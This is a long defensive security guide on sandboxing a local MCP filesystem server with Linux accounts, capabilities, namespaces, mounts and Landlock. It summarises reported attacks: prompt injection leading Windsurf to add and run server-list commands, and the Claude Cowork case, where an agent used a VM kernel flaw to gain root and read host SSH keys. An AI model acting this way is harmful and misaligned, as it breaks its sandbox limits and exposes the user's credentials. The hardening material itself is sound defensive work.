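The security company OX Security and Anthropic are in a dispute over the agent application's server list. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that MCP's official software libraries run whatever launch command the configuration contains. If the command starts a server, the application connects to it. Otherwise, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

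Many of the affected products are web platforms where a remote user could enter a launch command. The most important finding for Ana is about coding assistants that can edit their own server lists. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, a prompt injection could add an entry to the list, and Windsurf then ran the new command without asking the user. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists this flaw as CVE-2026-30615, affecting all versions. Elsewhere the company calls the attack "zero-click", which is an exaggeration because, in its own description, the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it.

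According to the advisory, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot have the same weakness but require at least one user action before the file changes. The user may approve the edit without knowing what it contains.

Anthropic told OX Security that this is "expected behavior" and not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX Security's account that Anthropic regards the launch mechanism's design as a secure default and leaves developers to check commands. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with these launch commands.

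Anthropic has a point about the mechanism. Starting a local server means running a program, and the Model Context Protocol's security policy states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy also warns that the standard input and output transport "is not a sandbox". The launch function is dangerous only when someone untrusted can choose the command. OX Security's estimate of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is therefore weak evidence of how many people an attacker could reach, because downloading the library doesn't let a stranger edit the server list.

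The appeal to user permission is weaker. Permission protects Ana only if she sees the command and understands that approving the edit will run it. For one-click installation, Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, requires the application to show the exact command in full and obtain explicit approval, but concedes that users may still approve malicious commands. An agent that edits the list with an ordinary file-writing tool doesn't use one-click installation, and the approval prompt may present the change as one more file edit.

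OX Security's proposed remedies include a list of permitted commands and a "dangerous mode" that developers must switch on before they can use arbitrary ones. A list of permitted commands can still be bypassed. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but in OX Security's tests researchers got around the restriction in a single step because one of these commands could run others through its arguments. A fixed set of complete commands, arguments included, would be much harder to bypass. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's own installation was an exception to OX Security's successful tests, and concludes that effective checks at installation are possible.

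Some vendors rejected the reports because their products run the commands inside a sandbox such as Docker. OX Security accepts that this protects other users' data, but points out that attackers could still use the computing power to mine cryptocurrency or route their traffic through the service.

That defence works only if the launched command runs inside the sandbox. If Ana puts her filesystem server in a container but lets it write to the server list, her agent application reads the attacker's new entry on the host and starts the command there, under Ana's account. She can prevent this without waiting for either company by keeping the list somewhere the server can't write. If her application also reads a list from the project folder, she should turn that feature off or block writes to that file too.

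## User accounts and Linux capabilities

Ana's SSH key belongs to user id 1000, and her filesystem server runs as the same user, so the kernel lets the server open the key whenever the path check allows the request. If the server ran under its own account, the kernel would refuse to open the key even if the path check allowed the request.

### A separate account for the server

Suppose Ana creates an account named fileserver, with user id 1001, and runs the server under it. Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel decides whether to allow each request. Every file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits, one each for the owner, the group and everyone else. The bits in each set allow reading, writing and executing. On a directory, the execute bit instead allows searching, which means reaching an entry whose name the process already has.

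The kernel applies only one set of a file's permission bits to a process. It uses the owner's bits if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the group's bits if the owner doesn't match but one of the process's groups does, and the bits for other users if neither matches. The process also needs search permission on every directory along the path.

Ana's .ssh folder normally gives her full access and everyone else none. When a process with user id 1001 requests the key, the kernel stops at that folder and returns "Permission denied". Exploiting the 2025 link flaw would have failed there too. A compromised server is also refused, because the attacker's code still runs as user 1001.

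The separate account also protects Ana's running programs. Linux lets a process send signals to other processes with the same user id and, on some configurations, read their memory. A compromised server running as Ana might therefore read the key from the memory of a program that has loaded it.

A separate account doesn't protect files that every user may read. If all users can search Ana's home directory and read project-clients, a server with the old prefix flaw could still read that folder. A separate account also doesn't help with build scripts that the server may edit, because they run under Ana's account.

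Red Hat advises running MCP servers as a non-root user with minimal access to resources, but suggests reducing a local server's privileges "to that user's level where possible". A server with Ana's privileges could still read the key, because her own account can.

Her agent application can't switch accounts, since an ordinary process can't take on another user's id. Sudo is the standard tool for running commands as another user, and she can write a sudo rule that lets her start this one server as fileserver. The application can still exchange messages with the server over standard input and output. The fileserver account should be able to read the server's program files but not change them.

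### Granting access to the project

The new account can't edit the project yet. Ana could create a group containing both accounts, assign the project folder to it and give the group write access. Setting the folder's setgid bit would make new files inherit the group. But many systems give the group only read access to new files by default, so the server couldn't edit some of Ana's new files until she changed their permissions.

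An access-control list avoids this by adding entries for named users to a file's ordinary permissions:

```
setfacl -m u:fileserver:x /home/ana
setfacl -R -m u:fileserver:rwX,d:u:fileserver:rwX,d:u:ana:rwX \
  /home/ana/project
```

The first command lets the server pass through Ana's home directory without listing it. The second lets it read and write the project. The capital X grants search permission on directories without making ordinary files executable, and the entries that start with "d:" are defaults for new files.

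Ana needs a default entry of her own because the reference server replaces a file when it saves, so an edited file then belongs to fileserver. Without the entry, Ana might be able to read the edited file but not change it.

Search permission on the home directory also lets the server open any file there that everyone may read, if it tries the right name. Moving the project to a folder such as /srv/project avoids this. Ana should also look for hard links before running the second command, since permissions belong to the file and not its name. If her key had a second name inside the project, the command would grant the server access to the key.

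The list can make the project's .git folder read-only for the server, but the server could still rename that folder because it can write to the project folder. Setting the sticky bit on the project folder would prevent this, since only an entry's owner, the folder's owner or root could then rename or delete that entry. But the sticky bit would also stop the reference server from saving over Ana's files at the top level of the project, because saving uses a rename. A read-only mount protects .git without that side effect.

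### The parts of root's power

These checks don't bind root, but Linux has divided root's power into capabilities that an administrator can grant or withhold separately. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists what each one permits. Five matter most here:

| Capability | What it permits | What a compromised server could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| DAC_OVERRIDE | Bypassing read, write and execute checks on files | Read Ana's key and change almost any file it can see |
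| DAC_READ_SEARCH | Bypassing read checks on files, and read and search checks on directories | Read the key, and open files by an internal handle instead of a path |
| CHOWN | Changing any file's owner and group | Make itself the owner of the key |
| MKNOD | Creating special files, including those that represent devices | Try to read the disk directly, unless device rules prevent it |
| SYS_ADMIN | Mounting and unmounting filesystems, and many other administrative operations | Undo the mounts that hide files from it |

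The Linux manual calls SYS_ADMIN "the new root" because so many kernel checks accept it. DAC_READ_SEARCH is also broader than its name suggests, because it lets a process open a file by handle. This skips the path lookup, so hiding a directory from the server's file tree may not protect the files in it.

An ordinary filesystem server needs none of the five capabilities, because the kernel lets it read, create, rename and delete files wherever its account has permission. Red Hat notes that most MCP functions, including file operations, work without special kernel permissions, and recommends dropping every capability. An operator who adds DAC_OVERRIDE to fix a "Permission denied" error removes the protection that the separate account provides. Adding the missing entry to the access-control list is usually the better fix.

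### Setuid files and no_new_privs

A process that has dropped its capabilities can regain some by running certain programs. A setuid program runs with the user id of the file's owner instead of that of the person who started it. For example, the sudo command belongs to root, so it starts as root and then checks what the user is allowed to do. A program file can also give capabilities to the process that runs it. If any such program on the laptop has a flaw, a compromised server running as user 1001 could start it and try to become root.

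The kernel flag no_new_privs, available since Linux 3.5, prevents a process from gaining privileges by executing a program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the flag on itself, its later child processes inherit it, and nothing can unset it. Once the flag is set, setuid files run with the caller's own user ID, and capabilities attached to program files have no effect.

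A small launcher that already runs as fileserver should set the flag and then start the server. If Ana's agent application set the flag before calling sudo, sudo couldn't change accounts and the launch would fail.

The flag blocks only privileges gained by starting a program. A process that already has the SETUID capability can still change its user id, and any process can still receive an open file handle from another program.

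### Root inside a container

Many container images run their program as root by default. Without a user namespace, this root has the same user id, 0, as root on the host. The container's mounts and reduced set of capabilities limit what it can do, but Docker's default set still includes DAC_OVERRIDE, CHOWN and MKNOD. Root could therefore change every file in a project folder that the container can write to, including files that Ana had made read-only.

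It could also leave a root-owned setuid program there. If the host honours setuid files in that folder, any host account that ran the program would gain root's rights without exploiting a kernel flaw.

Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* recommends running the container's program as an unprivileged user, and remapping root only if the program must run as root. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example that drops all capabilities, sets no_new_privs and runs the container as user 1000. On a typical single-user Linux laptop, 1000 is the owner's user ID. If Ana copied the example unchanged, the kernel would treat the process in the container as Ana, and only the container's mounts would keep it from accessing her key.

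### The mapping 0 100000 65536

A user namespace gives a group of processes their own numbering of user ids. Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* defines each line of the mapping as three numbers: the first id inside the namespace, the first id outside it, and how many ids the range covers. Docker's *Key features and benefits* shows this line from inside a container:

```
0 100000 65536
```

For a container id c from 0 to 65535, the host id is

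h = c − 0 + 100000.

Root in the container, id 0, is therefore host id 100000. Container id 1000 is host id 101000, which is not Ana's account. The last host id in the range is 165535.

In the other direction, c = h − 100000. Ana's host id gives 1000 − 100000 = −99000, which is outside the range, so her files have no owner inside the container. The kernel reports them as belonging to id 65534, which most systems display as "nobody".

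The process in the container may have every capability, including DAC_OVERRIDE, but only within its namespace. The kernel lets it bypass a file's permissions only if the ids of both the file's owner and its group are in the mapping. Neither id is mapped for Ana's key, so root in the container has the same access to it as any unrelated user on the laptop, which is none. The kernel also ignores the setuid bit on files whose owner or group is unmapped, and lets a process create device files only if it has the capability to do so in the host's namespace.

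An attacker who escaped the container would still have host id 100000 or 101000, and neither owns anything in Ana's home directory. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers across many machines, and its *User Namespaces* reports that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical were not exploitable with user namespaces active.

### Restoring write access

The same id mapping also prevents the server from writing to Ana's project. The project belongs to her account, host id 1000, and normally only she can write to it, so a server running as host id 101000 gets "Permission denied". Making the project writable by everyone would fix the error but would also let every other account on the laptop change it.

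Ana could change the files' owner to 101000, but then she would no longer own her project. Changing the owner is also slow on large folders. Kubernetes (2026) describes how its software used to change the owner of every file in a shared folder before a container could start.

An id-mapped mount translates the ids at one mount point and leaves ownership on the disk alone. Linux has supported these mounts since version 5.12, and Kubernetes made user namespaces, which rely on them, generally available in version 1.36 in April 2026. The filesystem has to support them as well. The steps in Linux kernel documentation's *Idmappings* work out like this when the server, running as container id 1000, creates a file in Ana's project:

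1. The container's mapping turns 1000 into host id 101000.
2. The mount has the same mapping and applies it in reverse, so 101000 becomes 1000.
3. The filesystem writes 1000 to the disk, and the new file belongs to Ana.

Outside this mount, the server is still host id 101000. It can access the project's files as Ana but has only an unrelated user's access everywhere else, which is very close to what she originally wanted.

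If the mount maps the full range of ids, it also translates root's. A file that container root creates has owner id 0 in the container, 100000 on the host and 0 on the disk, so it belongs to the host's root on the disk, and the danger from setuid programs in the project returns. The server should therefore run as container id 1000, and the mount can map only that id, which prevents container root from creating files there.

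Another remedy is to keep the caller's id, so that container id 1000 is also host id 1000. Writes then work without a special mount. But the kernel again treats the server as Ana, so the server can read her key if it escapes the container.

### Rootless containers

By default, Docker creates containers through a background service that runs as root. In a rootless container, the container software itself runs under the user's account. Podman, another container program, works this way when an ordinary user starts it.

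An ordinary user may normally map only her own id, but most container images expect several. According to Red Hat, Podman gets the rest through a small privileged helper, which reads how many extra ids the administrator has assigned to each account. The default is 65,536. Red Hat's *Understanding user namespaces with rootless containers* warns that different users' id ranges should not overlap, because their containers could then share ids.

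Unlike the mapping above, Podman's default maps container id 0 to the user who started the container, and container ids from 1 upward to that user's extra ids. For Ana, container root is host id 1000, and container id 1000 is host id 1000 − 1 + 100000 = 100999. A program that an image runs as user 1000 will therefore fail to write to her project, even though her host id is also 1000.

Walsh, an engineer at Red Hat, tested four of Podman's modes by trying to modify a file in his home directory from inside a container. With Ana's ids in place of his, the results are:

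| Mode | Process in the container | On the host | Can it change Ana's file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | id 0 | id 1000 | Yes |
| keep-id | id 1000 | id 1000 | Yes |
| auto | id 0 | an extra id, such as 100000 | No |
| nomap | id 0 | id 100000 | No |

"Rootless" therefore refers to protecting the machine, not Ana. In the first two modes, an escaped process can't act as the host's root, but it can act as Ana and read her key. The other two modes block access to the key, but also to the project.

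Podman can change the project's owner to match the container, but Walsh found that this makes the files harder to manage. Ana would do better to use nomap with an access-control list that grants host id 100000 access to the project. If Podman needs search permission on her home directory to reach the folder, she can grant that to the same id. Her other containers in nomap mode will also have this id, so she shouldn't mount the project into them. Granting access through one of her groups is less convenient, because containers drop a user's additional groups by default.

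### The objection to user namespaces

Some administrators disable user namespaces for ordinary users because of the security risk. Since Linux 3.8, a process without any privileges can create a user namespace and receive a full set of capabilities inside it. It can't use them on Ana's files, but it can use them to mount certain filesystems and call other kernel code that previously only root could reach. A flaw in that code may let an ordinary account take over the whole machine.

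The Linux man-pages describe a problem of this kind that didn't involve a memory error. Some files give a group less access than everyone else. A member of that group could create a user namespace and leave the group, and the kernel would then apply the permission bits for everyone else instead of the group's. Linux 3.19 added a setting that blocks this.

The objection is to letting untrusted code create namespaces, and Ana can use a namespace without allowing that. A trusted launcher creates the namespace, sets up the mapping and then starts the server under a container id other than 0. The server normally loses all its capabilities when it starts.

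The launcher must also forbid new user namespaces inside the first one. Dropping capabilities isn't enough, because creating a user namespace doesn't require any, and no_new_privs doesn't prevent it either. Linux limits how many user namespaces can be created inside each existing one, and the launcher can set that limit to zero while it still has permission. A system-call filter can also block the request.

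This leaves Ana's other programs free to create user namespaces. Disabling user namespaces across the laptop would break rootless containers and the sandboxes of some browsers. Ubuntu instead restricts these namespaces by default and makes exceptions for particular programs. The separate fileserver account still works where an administrator has banned user namespaces altogether, since it doesn't use one.

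The evidence favours user namespaces for a server that would otherwise run as root in a container. The case is weaker for a server that already has its own account and no capabilities, because a namespace adds less protection and a careless setup exposes more of the kernel.

### macOS and Windows

On a personal Mac or Windows computer, one account usually owns the documents, the keys and the agent application. Neither system has user namespaces or Linux capabilities, but both support separate accounts and access-control lists, so the fileserver arrangement is still possible.

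Running the server under a separate user account is easier on a Mac than on Windows. On a Mac, sudo can start the server under another account and keep its standard input and output connected to the agent application. On Windows, the built-in runas command normally opens the program in a new console, which breaks that connection. Someone would have to write a launcher that passes the connection along, and few users will write one.

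Limiting the process is therefore often more practical than changing its account. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this on macOS with sandbox-exec, a system tool that restricts which paths a process can read and write. Apple has deprecated the tool, but it still works.

Docker Desktop is another option on both systems. It runs containers on a Linux kernel inside a virtual machine, so the accounts and capabilities described above apply there. Docker's *How does it work?* notes that Docker Desktop doesn't support the ordinary Docker engine's remapping option. Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation feature provides user namespaces instead.

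User ids inside the virtual machine don't protect files on the Mac or Windows host. The program that shares folders with the virtual machine generally opens them with the logged-in user's permissions, whatever id the container uses. Sharing the whole home directory may therefore give the container access to the SSH key, even if the server runs as an unprivileged user. The key stays out of the container if the user shares only the project folder.

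## Restricted mounts

Restricted mounts keep Ana's key out of the server's file tree, whereas the fileserver account leaves it there and relies on permissions to block the read.

### Forbidden files and absent files

If only permissions protect the SSH key, the kernel returns "Permission denied" when the server tries to open it. When the server's file tree contains only the project, the kernel finds no .ssh folder and returns "No such file or directory".

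Leaving files out protects overlooked files better than permissions do. Permissions have to be right on every file Ana owns, and a backup program that copies her .ssh folder with looser permissions can undo the protection. A file tree that Ana builds from a short list omits that copy by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends.

Permissions are still useful, because restricted mounts don't hide the key if the project contains a hard link to it.

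### Building the server's file tree

A mount makes a filesystem available at a directory, and a bind mount does the same with an existing directory. A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own list of mounts. According to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of its creator's list, so creating one hides nothing. The launcher has to do the rest before it starts the server:

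1. It creates the namespace and makes every mount in it private, so that later mounts don't pass between the namespace and the host.
2. It creates an empty in-memory directory, which will become the new root.
3. It bind-mounts the project and the few system directories the server needs into that directory.
4. It calls pivot_root, a system call that makes the new directory the root and moves the old root to a folder inside it.
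5. It detaches the old root. The path /home/ana/.ssh now leads nowhere in this namespace.
6. It closes any directory handles it still holds, gives up its capabilities and starts the server.

The launcher needs the SYS_ADMIN capability to set up the mounts, either on the host or inside a new user namespace. Few people write their own launcher. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, uses the program bubblewrap to restrict file access on Linux.

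The older chroot system call changes only the directory from which a process looks up absolute paths. The host's other files stay mounted in the same namespace, so a process can get back to them if it is allowed to call chroot again, as the root user normally is, or if its working directory is still outside the new root. For a server running under an ordinary account, chroot can hide the key, but it can't make one folder read-only and another writable. If the launcher detaches the old root instead, a second chroot call doesn't bring it back. An open handle to an outside directory is dangerous with either method, so the launcher closes any such handles.

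The launcher also has to keep the server from seeing the host's /proc, a directory in which the kernel presents information about running processes. Each process's entry there includes a link to that process's root directory. If the server runs as Ana and can see the host's /proc, it may be able to reach the whole file tree through the link for one of her other programs. Running the server in a separate process-id namespace with its own /proc prevents this.

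### What each mount option stops

| Option | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Creating, changing or deleting files through this mount | Reading secrets, and writing through another mount of the same folder |
| nosuid | Setuid bits and file capabilities on this mount taking effect | Running programs with the server's existing rights |
| nodev | Using device files on this mount to access devices | Device files on other mounts, such as /dev |
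| noexec | Running a program file directly from this mount | An interpreter reading a script from it |
| nosymfollow | The kernel following symbolic links on this mount | Hard links, and new symbolic links that programs elsewhere follow |
| Private propagation | Later mounts and unmounts passing between the namespace and the host | Changes to shared files, and mounts already in the copied list |
| In-memory directory (tmpfs) | Files remaining after the server stops, and unlimited growth if it has a size limit | Misuse while the server runs |

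The options apply to a single mount, and the same folder can have several mounts. If Ana's project is mounted with nosuid and noexec in the server's namespace, programs on the host still access it through the host's own mount, which those options don't affect. A setuid program that container root leaves in the project is therefore still dangerous unless the host's mount also has nosuid.

Noexec is also weak against a compromised reference server because Node.js is an interpreter. The attacker's code can write a script to the project and have Node.js load and run it, which the kernel handles as an ordinary file read.

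Making a mount read-only can leave the mounts nested inside it writable. Suppose Ana has mounted an encrypted disk at /home/ana/project/data. A plain bind mount of the project leaves out the disk and shows the empty folder underneath. A recursive bind mount includes the disk, but setting the read-only flag only on the project's mount leaves the disk writable. Since Linux 5.12, a launcher can apply the flag to the project's mount and all the mounts nested inside it in one call. Docker does this by default from version 25 on kernels that support it.

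Private propagation keeps that disk out of the server's view if Ana mounts it after the server has started. Linux man-pages notes that systemd, which starts most Linux systems, marks all mounts as shared. The unshare command makes them private again in a new namespace, but a launcher that calls the kernel directly must do this itself. A third setting, slave, passes new mounts from the host into the namespace but not back, so the disk would still appear in the server's view.

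The `nosymfollow` mount option, available since Linux 5.10, breaks projects that use symbolic links internally. Ana can usually do without it, because her SSH key isn't in the server's tree and a link to it won't resolve there. But a compromised server can still create such a link, and a program on the host, where the key exists, may follow it. For example, if Ana later archives the project with a tool that follows links, the archive will contain her key.

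### The mount table for Ana's server

| Path in the server's view | Source | Options |
|---|---|---|
| /usr and /opt/fileserver | The host's Node.js, system libraries and server code | Read-only, nosuid, nodev |
| /home/ana/project | Ana's project | Read-write, nosuid, nodev, noexec |
| /home/ana/project/.git | The project's Git data | Read-only, nosuid, nodev, noexec |
| /tmp | New in-memory directory, at most 100 MB | Read-write, nosuid, nodev, noexec |
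| /proc | New, showing only the server's own processes | Nosuid, nodev, noexec |
| /dev | A few harmless devices, such as /dev/null | Nosuid, noexec |

All the mounts are private. The folder /home/ana exists only to hold the project, which keeps its usual path so that paths Ana types still work. If she installed Node.js with a version manager, it may be in her home directory, in which case she would need to install it system-wide or mount that one folder read-only. The server also needs permission to write to the project, which an access-control list or an id-mapped mount can provide.

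With this table, the two flaws from 2025 would have exposed very little, because neither project-clients nor the key exists in the server's tree. That remains true even if an agent application declares Ana's whole home directory as a root.

Separate mounts break some file operations. The kernel blocks renaming a file from one mount to another, even when both are on the same disk. If Ana adds a second allowed directory with its own mount, a tool that moves files by renaming them will fail to move them between the two directories.

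The table doesn't hide secrets inside the project. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to code can expose passwords and keys in files such as .env and .npmrc, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. Ana could instead mount an empty file over .env, but moving the secrets out of the project is more reliable. The kernel doesn't let a process in a less privileged namespace remove a mount it inherited from the host, but the mount disappears if a program outside that namespace replaces the file. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so saving .env on the host could expose the new version to the server.

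### Container configurations in the documentation

In 2025, the reference server's readme gave a Docker command that bind-mounts each chosen folder under /projects and makes /projects the allowed directory. Adding "ro" to a mount makes that folder read-only. The most valuable effect of Ana's mount table is that it keeps the rest of her home directory out of the container. But the command leaves the container's own files writable and doesn't set a user account, drop capabilities or disable the network.

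The readme's example also mounts a single file. Saving changes to that file fails because the reference server saves with a rename, and the kernel doesn't allow a rename to replace a mount point. Mounting the file's folder avoids the error.

Anthropic's hardened container is closer to Ana's table. It makes the container's root filesystem read-only and provides two in-memory directories, a 100 MB /tmp and a 500 MB home directory for the agent, both mounted with noexec and nosuid. It also mounts the code read-only because the example is for an agent that analyses code without changing it.

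MCP also lets a server label a tool as read-only. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025) proposes that the program running the container use this label to mount filesystems read-only. A malicious server that falsely claimed to be read-only would only lose write access. But the mount restricts the whole process, not just the labeled tool. The reference server has tools for both reading and writing, so Ana would have to run a separate read-only copy to benefit.

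### A writable project with files that Ana will run

The mount table still lets the server change a build script that Ana later runs on the host. She can protect particular files, review all changes before they reach the project, or make the whole project read-only.

Protecting particular files takes the least work. The read-only mount over .git blocks the agent's changes to hooks and Git settings, but Ana's own Git can still write there because it uses the host's mount. She can do the same for editor settings and for the agent application's server list if the project contains one. The agent then can't change those settings even when she wants it to.

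A read-only mount over .git/hooks alone isn't enough, because the server could rename the .git folder, taking the mount with it, and create a new .git. Making .git itself a mount point in the server's namespace prevents the rename. A mount over the single file .git/config disappears when Ana changes a setting, because Git replaces the file. If the project has no server list yet, the launcher must create an empty one to mount over, or the server can create its own. If Ana deletes .git and clones the repository again, she has to restart the server to restore the protection.

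Ana can't rely on her tools to ask before they use such files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code, which ran hooks defined in a repository's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read project settings only after the user agrees. A read-only mount wouldn't have helped because the file came with the repository, but it would stop an agent from adding a similar hook later.

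Build scripts are harder to restrict, since editing them may be part of the agent's job. A copy-on-write workspace lets the server edit everything without touching the real project. On Linux, an overlay filesystem combines the project, which it treats as read-only, with an empty writable layer and presents them to the server as one folder. When the server changes a file, the kernel copies the file to the writable layer and changes the copy. When the server deletes a file, the writable layer records the deletion. Anthropic recommends this for users who want to inspect changes before applying or discarding them.

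Until Ana applies the changes, her build on the host uses the old files, so she has to run the build in a sandbox that shares the overlay to test the agent's work. She shouldn't edit the original project while the overlay is in use, because Linux doesn't define what the combined view will then show. A full copy of the project avoids this problem but takes more disk space.

The protection depends on Ana's review of the changes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. One review at the end is probably easier than dozens of interruptions, but Ana could still miss one line in a long list of changes. She should compare the two folders with a read-only tool that includes hidden files, because opening the changed copy in an editor or running Git there could execute the settings she wants to check.

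Making the whole project read-only removes the problem, because the server can't write to any file that Ana's tools trust. The model can still summarise the project, which is all Ana asked for at the start, and propose changes as text for her to apply. But it can't edit any files directly, even to make harmless changes to notes and source code.

Ana should mount the project read-only when she only wants answers. When she wants the agent to edit files, she should always protect .git and the settings files. She should also add a copy-on-write layer if the project contains material from strangers or she plans to leave the agent unattended.

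### The whole disk in Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork had a strong sandbox, but its mount was much too wide. On 23 July 2026, the company Accomplish AI disclosed a problem it called SharedRoot, which affected sessions that ran locally on a Mac. According to The Hacker News, Cowork gave the virtual machine that ran the agent's commands read-write access to the Mac's entire disk, through a mount that only the virtual machine's root user could see.

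The researchers connected one folder and sent one short message. The agent used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to become root there. It could then use the logged-in user's rights to read and write files all over the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. No permission prompt appeared. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users were exposed.

Root access in the virtual machine was enough to reach the host's files because the host had already shared them. In May 2026, Anthropic had written that Cowork mounted the user's chosen workspace and the .claude folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". The second claim was true for the session's ordinary account but not for root.

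Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix, according to The Hacker News, although the same article also describes the flaw as patched. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* repeats the account of the closure. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), Anthropic closed the report because the finding depended on a flaw in Linux, not Cowork, and the Linux fix would resolve it.

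A fixed kernel stops this attack, but the disk would still be exposed to the next attacker who found a way to become root. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that there is probably always another flaw that allows this. The company recommended sharing only the connected folders, which would have kept the SSH keys out of reach. At a minimum, it recommended making the whole disk read-only, which would have prevented changes to the Mac but still let root read the keys.

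Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that since 6 October 2026 all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans run on Anthropic's servers, and users can no longer choose to run them only on their own computers. Tasks they started locally before that date can continue locally. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that local sessions remain available for existing desktop deployments, but not whether Anthropic has narrowed the disk share.

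A cloud session can request files from the user's computer only through the desktop app, and only from connected folders. New cloud tasks therefore no longer use the virtual machine's mount, but the boundary is now a check in an application that runs with the user's rights, much like the path check in Ana's server. Any local files the session opens go to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that computer use, which lets Claude operate the screen and keyboard, isn't limited to the connected folders.

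Neither version of Cowork restricts a local filesystem server. Anthropic had moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine by May 2026, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. These servers run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so someone who adds a filesystem server to Cowork has to restrict the server's file access separately.

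## Kernel-enforced rules on a single process

Someone who adds a filesystem server to Cowork, or to any agent application that starts it with the user's rights, can confine the server without building a container. Linux and macOS let a launcher attach rules to a process, and the kernel checks the process's requests against them. Ana's server can keep running under her account, with her SSH key still in its file tree, but the kernel will refuse to open the key for it.

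### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process give up access to files. It doesn't require root, a second account or a namespace. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents three system calls, which create a set of rules, add rules to it and apply it. In simplified form, a launcher for Ana's server would use them like this:

```
rules = create_ruleset(read, list, write, create, delete,
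                       move, truncate, execute)
add_rule(rules, "/usr",              read, list, execute)
add_rule(rules, "/opt/fileserver",   read, list)
add_rule(rules, "/home/ana/project", read, list, write, create,
                                     delete, move, truncate)
set_no_new_privs()
restrict_self(rules)
start the server
```

A real server needs a few more entries, such as /dev/null.

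The first call lists the actions that the ruleset controls. The kernel denies those actions everywhere except where a rule allows them, but the ruleset doesn't restrict unlisted actions. If the launcher doesn't list "truncate", the server can empty files that the ruleset doesn't let it open for writing.

After the restrict_self call, the process can add more rulesets, up to 16 in total, but it can't remove any. An action has to pass every ruleset as well as the ordinary permission checks. Child processes inherit the rules, so a compromised server can't escape them by starting another program.

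Each rule refers to a directory that the launcher has opened, so the wording of a path doesn't matter. If the server follows a symbolic link from the project to the key, the kernel checks the key's actual location and denies access. This would have blocked an attack using the 2025 link flaw. An existing hard link to the key in the project would still work, because the kernel finds the file inside the project. A compromised server can't create that hard link itself, since Landlock blocks any move or link that would give a file more access rights in its new directory.

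Landlock also stops a confined process from inspecting the memory of processes outside its sandbox. A compromised server therefore can't copy the key from another of Ana's programs, even though both run as user 1000.

Landlock can't make an exception inside a directory it has opened up. If one rule makes the project writable, another can't make .git read-only, because a single rule anywhere along the path is enough to allow the write. Ana could grant write access to each of the other folders separately, but the server then couldn't create files at the top level of the project. A read-only mount over .git works better. The launcher has to set it up before Landlock's file rules take effect, since a process under those rules can't change mounts.

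If Ana uses a copy-on-write workspace, her Landlock rule has to name the overlay's combined folder, because Landlock treats that folder as separate from the ones underneath.

### Landlock versions and gaps

Landlock's version number is called an ABI (application binary interface). The Linux manual page *landlock(7)* lists the kernel release for each of the first eight versions, and Salaün's documentation covers the later ones.

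| ABI | Linux release | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Control over reading, writing, executing, listing, creating and deleting |
| 2 | 5.19 | Control over moving and linking files between directories, which version 1 always blocks |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Control over TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over commands sent to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Control over signals and over abstract Unix sockets, which have no file path |
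| 7 | 6.15 | Logging options |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying rules to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | By 7.2 | Control over connecting to Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Control over UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting no_new_privs in the same call that applies the rules |
| 12 | In the October 2026 documentation | Control over Linux capabilities and new namespaces |

The entry for 7.3 comes from Salaün (2026), in *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, a request to include the change in that release.

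Version 9 matters if Ana uses an SSH agent, a program that holds her key in memory and signs logins on request. On an older kernel, a compromised server running as Ana could connect to the agent's Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, and log in to her other machines without reading the key.

The kernel's release number does not reliably indicate its Landlock version. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 has a kernel numbered 5.14, which would suggest version 1, but Openwall (2025) reports that Red Hat added features up to version 5. A launcher should query the running kernel for its Landlock version.

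Before version 8, applying a ruleset restricted only the calling thread and any threads or processes it created later. Node.js runs several threads, so the launcher should apply the rules before it starts Node.js.

No version of Landlock restricts changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps, or reading its size and dates. A compromised server running as Ana couldn't read her key, but it could make the key and its folder readable by every account on the laptop. The separate fileserver account prevents this, because an ordinary user can't change the permissions of someone else's file. Landlock's file rules don't apply to files the process opened before the rules took effect, so the launcher should close any handles the server doesn't need.

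### What a seccomp filter can see

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs whenever a process makes a system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it or end the process. It receives the call's number and the values in the processor's registers, but it can't read the process's memory.

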